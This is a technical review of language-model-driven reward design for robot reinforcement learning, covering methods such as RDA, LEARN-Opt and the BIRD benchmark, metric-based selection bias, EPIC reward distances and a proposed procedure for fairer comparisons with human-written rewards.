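Lee and colleagues presented RDA ("reward design agent") at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in 2026. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* summarises their concern that a search guided by success rates can produce policies that reach the goal while ignoring the instruction.

In RDA, a vision-language model, which can read both images and text, first divides the instruction into subtasks. For the cabinet, these might be reaching the handle, gripping it and pulling the door open. After the policies are trained, the model scores each one on every subtask, using frames from its attempts. RDA selects the reward with the highest average score in each round. It then revises the reward and the list of subtasks, and new policies can continue from the best earlier one.

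An average over subtask scores can rank policies that the task metric F scores equally. If no policy opens the cabinet, F is zero for all of them, but the subtask average is still higher for a policy that reaches the handle than for one that doesn't.

The two measures can also disagree. Suppose one arm reaches and grips the handle perfectly but opens the door only a fifth of the way. Its subtask scores are 1, 1 and 0.2, for an average of 0.73. Another arm hooks the door with its elbow and opens it fully, scoring 0.5, 0 and 1, for an average of 0.5. RDA would keep the first arm's reward, while selecting by F would keep the second's. The better choice depends on whether the person just wanted the door open or wanted the arm to use the handle.

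### A model writes its own metrics

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* introduces LEARN-Opt, in which a language model writes the metric as well as the reward. The model receives a text description of the robot and the task. It proposes a measure of good behaviour and writes code to compute it from recorded states and actions. It then writes a second function that ranks the candidate rewards by this measure.

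LEARN-Opt repeats this process three times to create three "analysers" and selects a candidate by their majority vote. The analysers stay the same for the rest of the search, so they give consistent scores, unlike a judge that assesses each clip afresh.

The researchers compared LEARN-Opt with Eureka on five simulated tasks, running ten searches per task with each method. Both methods used GPT-4.1 nano, a small, inexpensive model. The researchers trained policies on every final reward with four new random seeds and scored the policies with human-written metrics. They also tested a version of LEARN-Opt that used those metrics during the search.

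| Task and measure | Reference reward | Eureka, average | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt given F, average | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing, angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 6.88 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.01 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 4.53 | 5.42 |
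| Cabinet, fraction of steps open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

The paper concludes that LEARN-Opt is comparable to Eureka or better, and that the average candidate fails. Each candidate in this average is the final reward of a complete search, after selection and revision. The average result was still worse than the reference reward on all five tasks. The same was true of Eureka, which used F to guide its search.

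LEARN-Opt's best results beat the reference reward on four of the five tasks. However, the researchers used the human-written metric F to pick the best of the ten searches. LEARN-Opt's own analysers vote only on candidates within a search, and the paper describes no way to choose between finished searches without F. Someone who runs LEARN-Opt once on a new task should therefore expect results closer to those in the average column.

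Selection can account for most of the difference between the two columns. On the cabinet task, the ten final rewards averaged 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.18. Under the normal model, the best of ten such rewards would be expected to score about 0.43, and the reported best scored 0.52. The researchers used the same four seeds to choose that reward and to report its score, so some of the score is probably luck.

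The cabinet task is also a real example of a gain that shrinks after retraining. With the random seed used in the search, policies trained on LEARN-Opt's final rewards kept the cabinet open for 36 percent of the steps on average. With new seeds, they kept it open for 15 percent. The researchers point out that the drop doesn't matter to someone who only wants a good policy and can keep the one from the search. Eureka's results did not drop on this task, but they were very poor with either kind of seed.

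Comparing LEARN-Opt with and without F isolates the metric's effect better than comparing LEARN-Opt with Eureka, because the rest of the system stays the same. F helped a lot on the quadcopter and ant tasks, made almost no difference on the humanoid and cabinet tasks, and came with a worse average on pole balancing. The comparison with Eureka also reflects other differences between the systems. On the cabinet task, for instance, the researchers blame Eureka's failure on source code that didn't match the task description, whereas LEARN-Opt used a description they had adapted from documentation and source code.

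The human-written metrics also influenced LEARN-Opt's design. The researchers chose the number of analysers and measurements by checking how often LEARN-Opt's choices matched those made using the metrics on three of the five tasks in the main comparison.

### One model and equal budgets

These studies used different language models, tasks and amounts of training, so their results can't show which substitute for F works best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a preprint from October 2026, comes closest to a fair test. It introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs published methods as different settings of the same program, so methods that share a step also share the code for it.

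The comparison covers 21 tasks:

- ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World
- five simpler movement and control tasks from MuJoCo
- four tasks from Assistax, in which a robot helps a person with things like eating or brushing teeth
- two tasks from HumanoidBench, walking and crawling

Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and all methods used the same learning algorithm on a given benchmark. Each search had five rounds of eight candidates and trained 40 policies, except for CARD, which trained four and ran only on Meta-World and MuJoCo. The researchers ran ten searches per method on each Meta-World and MuJoCo task, and five on each other task.

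The comparison covered six published methods. Eureka, RF-Agent, REvolve, R* and CARD had access to a human-written metric during the search, and only RDA worked without one. REvolve ran in its automated form, so its results provide no evidence about human judges. It also used three groups of rewards instead of 13, because eight candidates per round would have left 13 groups nearly empty.

REvolve performed best on every benchmark except HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. None of the other methods consistently beat another by more than the margin of error. RDA's results were less consistent on Assistax and HumanoidBench. The researchers suggest that success on these tasks is hard to see, since a video may not show whether a robot has pressed hard enough to scratch an itch.

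The "supervised" methods in this comparison did not always select by F. On Meta-World, they ranked rewards by the benchmark's success flag, which is also the basis of the final score. On the other 11 tasks, they ranked rewards by the policies' scores on the reference reward. In HalfCheetah running, for example, the reference reward favors speed and penalizes effort, while the final score measures only the distance covered. Humans wrote both measures, but selecting by the reference reward gives less of an advantage on the final test than selecting by F.

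### Thirty design choices

The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied. They used nine tasks and five seeds per combination. To combine the results, they divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the original methods' scores on that task.

Only four choices clearly helped:

- showing the model the last four turns of its history
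- summarising the feedback
- testing the snapshot of the policy that scored highest under its own reward
- using task success to rank the candidates

If none of the 30 choices had any effect, fewer than one on average would appear to help by chance, given 95 percent intervals. The four results are therefore unlikely to all be flukes, though any one of them could be.

The last choice on the list is direct evidence that the metric matters, but the paper doesn't specify which ranking signal was replaced by task success. In RDA, it would have been the model's rating. In Eureka, on the MuJoCo tasks, it may have been the reference reward, in which case part of the benefit came from replacing one human-written measure with another.

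Choosing the snapshot doesn't require F. Asking the judge several times about the same policy did not clearly help. That would make sense if the judge's errors were mostly systematic, since repeating a question only averages out random errors.

### Changing only the ranking signal

The researchers built a stronger metric-free method, ERA-U, by adding five features to RDA:

- The language model explains its design before writing the reward.
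- The system uses the snapshot that scored highest under its own reward.
- The judge gives continuous scores, and gives them twice.
- The judge sees numerical information about the robot's state as well as images.
- The current best reward stays unless a new one beats it.

ERA-S differs from ERA-U in one setting. ERA-U ranks candidates by the judge's rating, while ERA-S ranks them by the reference reward or, on Meta-World, by the success flag. Both methods give the language model the judge's feedback on each subtask, so comparing their results shows what a human-written measure adds to the ranking step.

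To compare methods across tasks, the researchers matched every search of one method against every search of another on the same task. The search with the higher final score won, and they converted the wins into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. ERA-S had the highest rating, followed by ERA-U.

ERA-U never saw F or the reference reward during a search, but it did better than most methods that used them. The paper reports that ERA-U ranked above every supervised method except REvolve, although ERA-U's second place would put it above REvolve too. Presumably its lead over REvolve was within the margin of error.

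Ratings based on wins don't show how large the differences are, so beating ERA-U by one percentage point on a task counts as much for ERA-S as beating it by 50. The paper does not state whether the gap between their overall ratings is larger than chance would produce. The results on individual tasks suggest that the human-written measure helped fairly often. Excluding one task that every method solved, ERA-S had the highest average score on nine of the other 20 tasks and ERA-U on three. They tied on one, and older methods led on seven.

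The experiment may understate the usefulness of the human-written measure for two reasons. The researchers tuned the settings with the judge doing the ranking and did not retune them for ERA-S. ERA-S also ranked by the final score, F, on only ten of the 21 tasks. A version tuned for F and ranked by F on every task might have a larger lead.

### Tuning with the true scores

ERA-U does not use F to rank rewards, write feedback, pick snapshots or stop training, but the researchers did use F to design the method. They compared the true success rates of 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. They stopped when one configuration, which became ERA-U, scored 0.21 higher than RDA (95 percent interval 0.11 to 0.32).

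This was also a search that selected by F, so the 0.21 is probably too high. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.054. If all 24 configurations had been equally good and equally noisy, the best would still have appeared about 0.1 better than average by luck. ERA-U also trained 40 policies per search, whereas most of the other configurations trained 24 to 30.

The held-out tasks are a better test. ERA-S and ERA-U still ranked first and second when the researchers removed the four tuning tasks, and again when they removed all seven tasks they counted as part of development. The ablation of 30 choices used four more tasks outside those seven: opening a window, closing a window, and two from MuJoCo. The snapshot choice was the clearest improvement in that ablation. If those results guided the design, some of the remaining tasks were not completely new to the method. Still, one yes-or-no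 decision about snapshots could carry over very little information about any particular task.

Eureka needs F for every new task. ERA-U needed F only during development and could now run on a task that has no metric. It still depends on having some measurable tasks for development, preferably ones that resemble the new task.

The tuning makes ERA-U's win over the older methods less convincing. The researchers tuned ERA-U for this model and this amount of training, but made no similar effort for Eureka or RF-Agent. Some of ERA-U's advantage may therefore come from better settings, and a tuned Eureka might overtake it.

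### Where the judge is least reliable

The researchers compared ratings from the judge, Claude Opus 5, with benchmark scores on clips that people had also rated, with all ratings and scores on a scale from 0 to 1. People's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy was poor, middling or good. The judge's ratings differed by about as much as people's on poor policies and slightly less on middling ones, but by about 0.42 on average on high-scoring ones.

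The judge's average error of 0.42 must come mostly from underrating, because the scale ends at 1 and a policy with a benchmark score of 0.8 can be rated at most 0.2 too high. The judge therefore often fails to recognise success.

For selection, the size of the judge's error matters less than whether it changes the ranking. If the judge rated every good policy 0.4 too low, it would still rank those policies correctly against each other, though it might confuse them with middling ones. If it recognised success in some clips but missed it in others, a worse reward could easily score higher than the best one.

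Adding a random error from the judge, j, to the earlier formula for the true gain from selection gives a rough idea of the possible cost:

$$\text{true gain} = m_n\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2+j^2}}$$

If the judge's errors are normally distributed around zero, average deviations of 0.23 and 0.42 correspond to j values of about 0.29 and 0.53. The table shows the gains for the best of 16 candidates when the error from a single training run, e, is 0.10. The first row uses the spread from the invented cabinet example, and the second uses the very rough estimate of 0.31 from BIRD's button-pressing round.

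| Spread of candidates (s) | Selected by F | Judge with j = 0.29 | Judge with j = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

In the cabinet example, selecting by F raised the model's result from 40 percent to 62, above the expert's 55. Selecting by the better of the two judges would raise it only to 52. The same 16 rewards could therefore score above or below the expert depending on the ranking method.

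The calculation probably exaggerates the loss because it treats every deviation as random, but it may help explain why ERA-U can perform well despite an unreliable judge. When some rewards work and others fail completely, even a rough judgement will usually pick a good one. The judge becomes less useful later in a search, when most candidates are good and the differences between them are small. The researchers suggest that this could limit the quality of the policies a metric-free search can find.

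### How necessary the metric is

BIRD shows that a search can find good rewards without using a human-written measure on each task. Using a judge that looks at images and numbers, it outperformed most of the older metric-selected methods with the same number of training runs. This is strong evidence that such searches don't depend entirely on F, at least with a recent model and robot tasks of this kind.

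The metric still seems to help when it is available. ERA-S did better than ERA-U, and ranking by task success was among the few choices that clearly improved results. LEARN-Opt did better with F on two of five tasks. In REvolve, however, human-guided searches beat metric-guided ones. The people guiding those searches supplied detailed comments as well as a ranking.

The judge also depends on people to choose and check its inputs. BIRD had to re-render some clips because the camera angle hid the outcome the judge was supposed to assess, and it also found errors in task descriptions. For some tasks, choosing the inputs requires knowing which quantities determine success. For example, giving the judge the contact force on a patient's arm makes assessment easier, but someone first has to recognise that the force matters.

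Claude Opus 5 may also have seen the reference rewards or success tests during training, even though the search never showed them to it. The benchmarks are public, and the researchers acknowledge that information about them could have leaked into the model. *REvolve* renamed the variables and left the simulator's name out of the prompt to reduce this risk. A private task would better test what a model can do without F.

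BIRD's comparison of methods includes no policies trained on the reference rewards, so it doesn't show whether ERA-U's rewards beat those of human experts. The other studies compare their rewards with human-designed ones, but only REvolve, which used 1,400 human comparisons per search, beat them on every task. LEARN-Opt and the Gran Turismo system used weaker models than BIRD did, so both might do better with newer models.

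## Checking which objective the selected reward expresses

A search selects a reward because the policy trained on it scores highly, either on the task metric, F, or with a judge. The score measures the policy's behavior, so it doesn't establish which goal the reward's code expresses. That goal could be the language model's reading of the task description, the goal that F measures, or the goal people intended when they set the task.

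A task's description and its fitness function F can differ even when the task is simple. Eureka's humanoid task was described as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and F measured the distance covered. A humanoid that moves forward in squat jumps can score well on F, but few people who asked for a running robot would be satisfied with it.

### What a good policy reveals about its reward

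Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, pointed out that when a reward is judged by the policy trained on it, a reward that matches what people want can still fail because the algorithm learns poorly from it. A reward that expresses the wrong goal can also pass, because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour in a given environment.

Suppose a reward gives 1 for an open cabinet and, because of a coding error, 2 for a cabinet that has fallen over. If the simulated arm is too weak to tip the cabinet, training will teach it to open the door, and F will give it the maximum score. Training a stronger arm on the same reward would teach it to knock the cabinet over.

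One of Eureka's published rewards contains a real mistake that F did not expose. The task is to turn an object in a robot hand. The code compares the object's orientation with the target by multiplying two sets of four numbers, called quaternions, into a single value d. A correctly oriented object gives a d of either 1 or −1, because every orientation has two equivalent descriptions with opposite signs. An object half a turn away gives 0. The orientation term is

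$$\exp(-0.5 \times \min(d,\, 1-d))$$

It equals 1.65 when d is −1, but 1 when d is 1 or 0. Depending on the sign of d, its value can therefore be the same when the object is half a turn off as when the object is in the right position. Policies trained on this reward still did better than those trained on the human reward, with a normalised score of 1.45.

### EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing reward functions directly, without training policies. The difficulty is that two rewards can look very different and still have the same best policies. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does the class of shaping terms that Ng, Harada and Russell described. In that kind of shaping, the designer gives each state s a value Φ(s), and a step from s to s′ earns an extra

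$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. If Φ is closeness to the cabinet's handle, the arm earns reward by approaching the handle and loses it again by moving away. Hovering near the handle earns nothing extra. The invented cabinet formula from the start of this report is different, because it pays for closeness at every step.

The distance measure that Gleave and colleagues designed is called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward R to a standard form that contains no shaping of this kind:

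$$\text{standard form} = R(s,a,s') - \mu(s) + \gamma\,\mu(s') - \gamma\,\bar{\mu}$$

Here μ(s) is the average reward for leaving s when the action a and the next state are drawn at random, and μ̄ is the same average with the starting state also drawn at random. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving s, it lowers μ(s) by the same amount, so subtracting μ(s) cancels the effect. The term for s′ does the same for the state the agent enters, and the last term removes any constant.

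EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions, meaning single steps from one state to the next, and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards about 0.71, and exactly opposite rewards 1. A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92.

Rewards that seem this close can still lead to different behaviour. In one of Gleave and colleagues' grid examples, two rewards 0.27 apart have the same best route on a firm floor, but on a slippery floor one of them favours a route further from a cliff edge. In a maze experiment, policies trained on rewards within about 0.1 of the true one came close to expert performance, and policies trained on learned rewards at 0.4 or more did badly. None of the learned rewards fell between those distances.

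Gleave and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an agent can lose by using one reward in place of another. In a finite environment, the loss is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert\, D}{1-\gamma}$$

where ‖R‖ is the size of the reward and K is larger the worse the sample covers what the best policies do. At a distance of 0.2, this comes to 3.2 × K‖R‖/(1 − γ). But the loss can never exceed 2 × K‖R‖/(1 − γ) anyway, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for distances above 0.125. *STARC* (2023) later proved that no distance built like EPIC is "sound", which roughly means that a small distance need not imply a small loss relative to what is at stake.

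### How close the winners are to the reference rewards

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses EPIC to measure the distance between the best reward and the reference reward after each of five rounds of search by Eureka, RDA, CARD and the Gran Turismo system. The researchers ran ten searches per task on the ten Meta-World tasks and four MuJoCo tasks.

On Meta-World, the average distance was about 0.2 for Eureka, RDA and CARD and about 0.3 for the Gran Turismo system, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On MuJoCo, the four methods averaged between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards.

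Further rounds generally did not bring the rewards closer. On Meta-World, every method's average distance rose slightly, by at most 0.06. Of the 40 combinations of method and task, the distance rose significantly in ten and fell significantly in one. On MuJoCo, it rose by 0.06 for Eureka and 0.08 for RDA, stayed flat for the Gran Turismo system and fell by 0.10 for CARD. Distance was almost unrelated to the trained policies' scores, with rank correlations of −0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on MuJoCo.

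The policies nevertheless improved during the search. The most plausible explanation is that the first round's rewards already expressed roughly the same goal as the reference reward, and that selection mainly improved how well a reward trains. EPIC would miss much of that improvement because it is designed to ignore scale, constant shifts and shaping (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025), and designers use shaping to make rewards denser and learning easier (*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, 2022).

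CARD's results support this explanation, because the first reward in each of its searches is a single draw, with no selection. CARD's Meta-World average was about 0.2 and changed little, so these first rewards must have been about that close too. Their goal came from the task description, the environment information and what the model already knew. On two MuJoCo tasks, Reacher and Swimmer, CARD's first rewards were little closer than random ones and later ones were closer, so feedback may have corrected the goal there.

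The reference reward is neither F nor a record of what people wanted. On Meta-World, it is a dense reward with terms for reaching, grasping and placing, so a model's reward with similar terms would be close to it even if both left out something that people care about.

The sample of transitions was also narrow. The researchers took 1,024 transitions from a competent policy, such as Meta-World's scripted one, so the distance measures how the rewards compare along a successful path. A loophole elsewhere would hardly affect it. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to demonstrate this problem. It matches the true reward everywhere except at one out-of-the-way spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's transitions and 0.40 on a mixture of expert and random behaviour. Policies trained on Mirage did about as badly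 as those trained on the worst learned rewards.

The model may have memorised the published reference rewards, which would also produce rewards that are close from the first round and never get closer. The larger distances on MuJoCo, whose reference rewards are also public, suggest that the model was not simply copying, but they don't rule out partial recall. The early-stopping rule in these runs used F, so F influenced which reward each round kept.

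### Why Eureka's rewards looked so different

Ma and colleagues found that Eureka's rewards correlated weakly with the human ones, and that the correlations tended to be weaker on harder tasks. The correlation was −0.26 for the faulty orientation reward and −0.30 for the cabinet reward with the normalised score of 11.98. Ma and colleagues suggest that human rewards are further from optimal on hard tasks, which leaves more room for different and better ones.

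This seems to contradict the result from BIRD, but the two studies measured different things:

| | BIRD | Eureka |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Correlation after removing shaping, converted to a distance | Correlation of the raw reward values |
| Transitions | 1,024 from a competent policy | All transitions from training on the Eureka reward |
| Tasks | Meta-World and MuJoCo | Isaac Gym |
| Model | Presumably Claude Opus 5, as in the main experiments | GPT-4 |

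Raw correlations can be low for rewards that express the same goal. If one reward is sparse and the other adds shaping, EPIC treats them as equivalent, but their raw values may be only weakly correlated. Steep functions can also lower the correlation. Suppose one reward equals the drawer's opening and another equals exp(20 × opening), as in Eureka's cabinet reward. Both increase as the drawer opens, but over openings of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, their correlation is only 0.78.

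The choice of transitions probably widened the gap between the studies. Eureka's sample comes from training runs, which include much clumsy early behaviour. Two rewards can rank clumsy movements differently even when they express the same goal, so this sample favours low correlations. BIRD's sample comes from successful paths, and it favours high correlations because most sensible rewards rise as the robot approaches the object, grips it and moves it.

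Claude Opus 5 may also write more conventional rewards than GPT-4 did, or have memorized more of the published ones. Measuring EPIC distance for Eureka's original rewards, on both kinds of transitions, would help distinguish these explanations. Without that measurement, Eureka's weak correlations are poor evidence that GPT-4's rewards express a different objective or a new principle of reward design.

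### When people prefer the lower score

Neither analysis compares a reward with what people wanted. For that, researchers have to show people the resulting behaviour.

For the running humanoid, Ma and colleagues used a version of Eureka in which GPT-4 wrote one reward per round and a person's comments replaced the automatic summary of training. The person described the first result as a "forward squat jump" and asked for running. The second humanoid alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, like a duck, and the third hopped on one foot. GPT-4's fourth reward dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso, so the person asked GPT-4 to restore it.

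The researchers then showed 20 students who were not involved in the project two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with human feedback and one of the best humanoid from the original search. A large majority preferred the one trained with feedback, although it ran a bit slower. Using F to choose between them would have favored the other. The preferred reward came from a search of only five candidates that did not use F for selection.

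The sample is small, and even 15 votes out of 20 would leave a 95 percent confidence interval of about 51 to 91 percent. More importantly, the students compared only two policies, so the result doesn't show how often human comments lead to behaviour that people prefer.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* covers far more policies but has only two raters, both of them authors. They watched 257 clips without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated whether the robot completed the task and, on every benchmark except MuJoCo, how natural its behaviour was, meaning how closely it matched what they expected. The table gives scores and completion ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

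| Benchmark | Clips | Tasks | Average benchmark score | Average completion rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

On Meta-World, the benchmark score matches human ratings about as closely as the ratings of different people match each other. The two raters' completion ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 on the 24 clips both saw.

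The low correlations on the other benchmarks have different causes. On Assistax, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark because they often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient, so the benchmark's scores may be the correct ones. On HumanoidBench, the raters gave much lower scores. The benchmark score in this comparison is the reference reward, which gives credit for upright, forward-moving behaviour that the raters did not consider walking or crawling. Most of their ratings were also near the bottom of the scale, which left little variation to correlate. The gap between the averages, 0.33 for the reference reward and 0.10 for the raters, is therefore more informative than the correlation of 0.26.

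Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Almost every other humanoid policy looked unnatural too, and 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. A low rating is expected for a robot that falls over, but these nine policies were successes according to the benchmark.

To check whether the learning algorithm was the cause, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies. Neither policy used a language model or training, so the weakness lies in the human-written reward. A reward that matched it perfectly, at an EPIC distance of 0, would have the same weakness.

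Naturalness is harder to judge than completion. The two raters' naturalness ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.54 on 17 shared clips, and the task descriptions usually didn't specify how the robot should move. High completion with low naturalness was also less common outside HumanoidBench. Across all the benchmarks, only 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings had low naturalness ratings.

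### Using one metric to select and to grade

The earlier formulas for selection can also describe a mismatch between F and what people want. Suppose a reward's average F score is q + g, where q is how well its policy does what people wanted and g is credit for something else, such as speed gained by flailing. If q and g vary independently and normally, with standard deviations s_q and s_g, the best of n rewards by F gains on average

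$$\text{in } q:\; m_n\,\frac{s_q^2}{\sqrt{s_q^2+s_g^2}} \qquad\qquad \text{in } g:\; m_n\,\frac{s_g^2}{\sqrt{s_q^2+s_g^2}}$$

With 16 candidates, s_q = 0.15 and s_g = 0.10, the winner's F score rises by 0.32. Of this increase, 0.22 comes from behaviour that people wanted and the other 0.10 does not.

These are the same numbers as in the cabinet example, where 0.10 of the gain was training luck. Retraining with new seeds removes the luck but not g, because g is a property of the reward. If F is also used to grade the final policies, the extra 0.10 counts as success again. An expert's reward that wasn't selected using F doesn't get this bonus, so a model's reward could beat it by up to 0.10 on F and still be no better at what people wanted. If the rewards that exploit F also tend to produce worse behaviour, selection improves q by less than the formula gives, and could reduce it.

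Using F twice probably does little harm on Meta-World, where success means something like an open drawer and F and the raters mostly agree. But on HumanoidBench, a search that selects by the reference reward can score higher on it without getting closer to walking.

A measure that the search didn't use can help show which objective the selected reward expresses. In an Assistax task where a robot scratches a patient's itch, one policy from a reward search scored well on the reference reward but poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to capture human preferences. Under this policy, the robot at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

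## Building a fairer comparison

To compare a model with a human expert fairly, researchers have to give both the same number of attempts, the same amount of training and the same access to the task metric, F. A measure that the search never used can reveal a bad winner, but it can't correct for one side having 400 attempts and the other having one.

### Two precedents

Research on few-shot learning has had a similar problem with selection. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) examined the claim that language models can learn a task from a few examples. The results depend heavily on the prompt's wording, and earlier researchers had often used many additional labelled examples to choose it. This resembles using F to pick a reward and then claiming that the method suits tasks without a metric.

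Perez and colleagues gave nine language models five examples each of 41 kinds of factual question, with about 12 candidate prompts per kind. They chose between the prompts using only those five examples. One of their methods was cross-validation, which hides one example at a time and checks how well the model predicts it from the others. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best prompt picked on held-out examples, and closed only 20 to 40 percent of the gap between the average prompt and the best one.

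ADAPET's score also depended on how its training settings were chosen. ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on a standard benchmark, averaged 77.2 with the best of 16 settings but 73.0 with the settings that cross-validation chose. An average setting scored 73.9. The cross-validated score was also lower than the published scores of two earlier methods that ADAPET had seemed to beat, 74.1 and 76.8.

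The drop is probably somewhat exaggerated. Perez and colleagues chose the best settings and scored them on the same data, so part of the 77.2 is luck. They also left the earlier methods' published scores unchanged, although they doubt that the designers of those methods worked without extra examples either.

The other precedent comes from domain generalization, where a system trained on some kinds of data, such as photographs and sketches, must work on a kind it has never seen, such as cartoons. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested nine algorithms on seven datasets with three ways of choosing the final model. Ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the state of the art on every dataset. The careful implementation may have mattered as much as the selection rules, so this parallel is looser.

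Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm without a selection strategy is incomplete. By that standard, the best-of-ten results for LEARN-Opt don't come from a complete metric-free method, because picking the best of the ten searches required F.

### The procedure

1. **State the claim.** "A model's typical reward is better than an expert's" needs a different experiment from "a model searching with F finds a better reward than an expert searching with F". Before training anything, researchers should write down which result would count against their claim. If they can't name one, the claim is too vague to test.

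2. **Declare every use of the metric.** This means answering the six audit questions for each side, including the human one, and counting how many policies F graded. Perez and colleagues recommend the same for few-shot learning, where every example that influenced a design decision should count as data. For a metric-free method, a simple check is to replace F with a function that raises an error. If the search crashes, it was still using F.

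3. **Cross the writer with the selection method.** Rewards from the model and from humans each get three treatments: a single draw, the best of n by F, and the best of n by a judge. Comparing the two writers under the same treatment keeps selection from favouring either. (ERA-S and ERA-U are the opposite kind of pair, with the same writer and different ranking signals.) The design fails if one writer knows more about the goal, for example because the human has read the code for F and the model has only a misleading description.

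4. **Match the candidates and the training.** Both sides should train the same number of candidates for the same number of steps, with the same rule for code that crashes. Warm starts can upset this balance. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, three methods started each policy from the best earlier one, so a policy in the fifth round could have five times as much training behind it as one that started from scratch. If one side's scores are still rising when training stops, the comparison partly measures speed of learning.

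5. **Tune the training settings for every arm or for none.** Settings that suit one side's rewards can decide the result. BIRD used a software library's default settings for every method on Meta-World and MuJoCo. The researchers also kept the learning algorithm weak on purpose, because a stronger one solves several Meta-World tasks under almost any reasonable reward. If they do tune, each arm should get equally many tuning runs, and these count as uses of F. A ranking that reverses when the learning rate changes says little about the rewards.

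6. **Add a random-search control.** A program without a language model proposes rewards, and F selects among them as usual. This shows how much of the result the search could achieve without the model. The control is uninformative if every random reward scores zero because the task is too hard, or if every reward succeeds because it is too easy.

7. **Retrain the winners on fresh seeds.** This removes the luck of the search run from the reported score. Single draws need the same treatment, and the final score should come from the last snapshot or from one chosen without F. If training is noisy but the winners' scores don't fall on average, the new runs may share seeds or starting positions with the old ones.

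8. **Grade on something the search didn't use.** A second metric, held-out tasks and blind human preference can each reveal a reward that did well by exploiting F. If the ranking of the writers changes, the original result depended on the choice of measure.

9. **Report performance at every n.** A result for 16 candidates may not hold for one or for 80. If a study has only one number per method, readers can't tell whether a different search budget would have changed the winner.

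Researchers should choose the second metric and the held-out tasks for the final grading before seeing any results. Perez and colleagues advise reporting how many times a method went through the final test, ideally once. For human preferences, researchers should pick clips by a fixed rule, such as taking the first test episode of each retrained policy, since choosing by hand may favour one side.

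Showing raters some clips twice, without telling them, tests whether their ratings are consistent. In BIRD's human study, raters who saw a clip again gave it the same completion rating in 84 percent of 19 cases and the same naturalness rating in 62 percent of 16 cases. If raters often contradict themselves, a small difference between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

### The crossed design in numbers

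Suppose the human side in the invented cabinet example also gets 16 variants. Suppose too that these average 55 percent, the same as the expert's single reward, and that the best of them by F reaches 66 percent after retraining. The middle column uses the better of the two judges from the earlier calculation.

| Writer | Single draw | Best of 16 by judge | Best of 16 by F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
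| Human | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Model minus human | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.04 |

The usual comparison puts the model ahead by 0.07, at 0.62 to the human's 0.55. With a single draw each, the model is 0.15 behind. With 16 candidates each and selection by F, it is 0.04 behind. The usual comparison includes the 0.22 that selection adds to the model's rewards but omits the 0.11 that selection would add to the human's.

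Selection helps the model more in this example because its rewards vary more. Under the normal distributions assumed earlier, the human variants have a standard deviation of about 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the model's rewards. The model would therefore catch up at about 75 candidates each and lead after that. Two studies could reach opposite conclusions and both be correct if they used different search budgets.

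The human rewards are the hardest part of the design to obtain. Researchers could ask 16 people for one reward each, but the results would then reflect differences between people as well as between drafts. They could ask one expert for 16 drafts, but the expert may put less effort into the later ones. The easiest option is to change the weights of the reference reward mechanically. If its author had already tuned it well, most changes will make it worse, so the original should be one of the 16 and also be reported separately.

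Small gaps take many runs to measure. In this example, the −0.15 gap would be twice its standard error with about ten single draws per writer, each trained once. The −0.04 gap would need about 50 complete searches per writer to reach the same ratio, with 16 candidates in each search and five retraining runs for each winner. Researchers could spread those searches over several tasks if the gap is similar on all of them.

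### What the search can do without the model

The random-search control can take two forms, depending on which part of the model's work it replaces.

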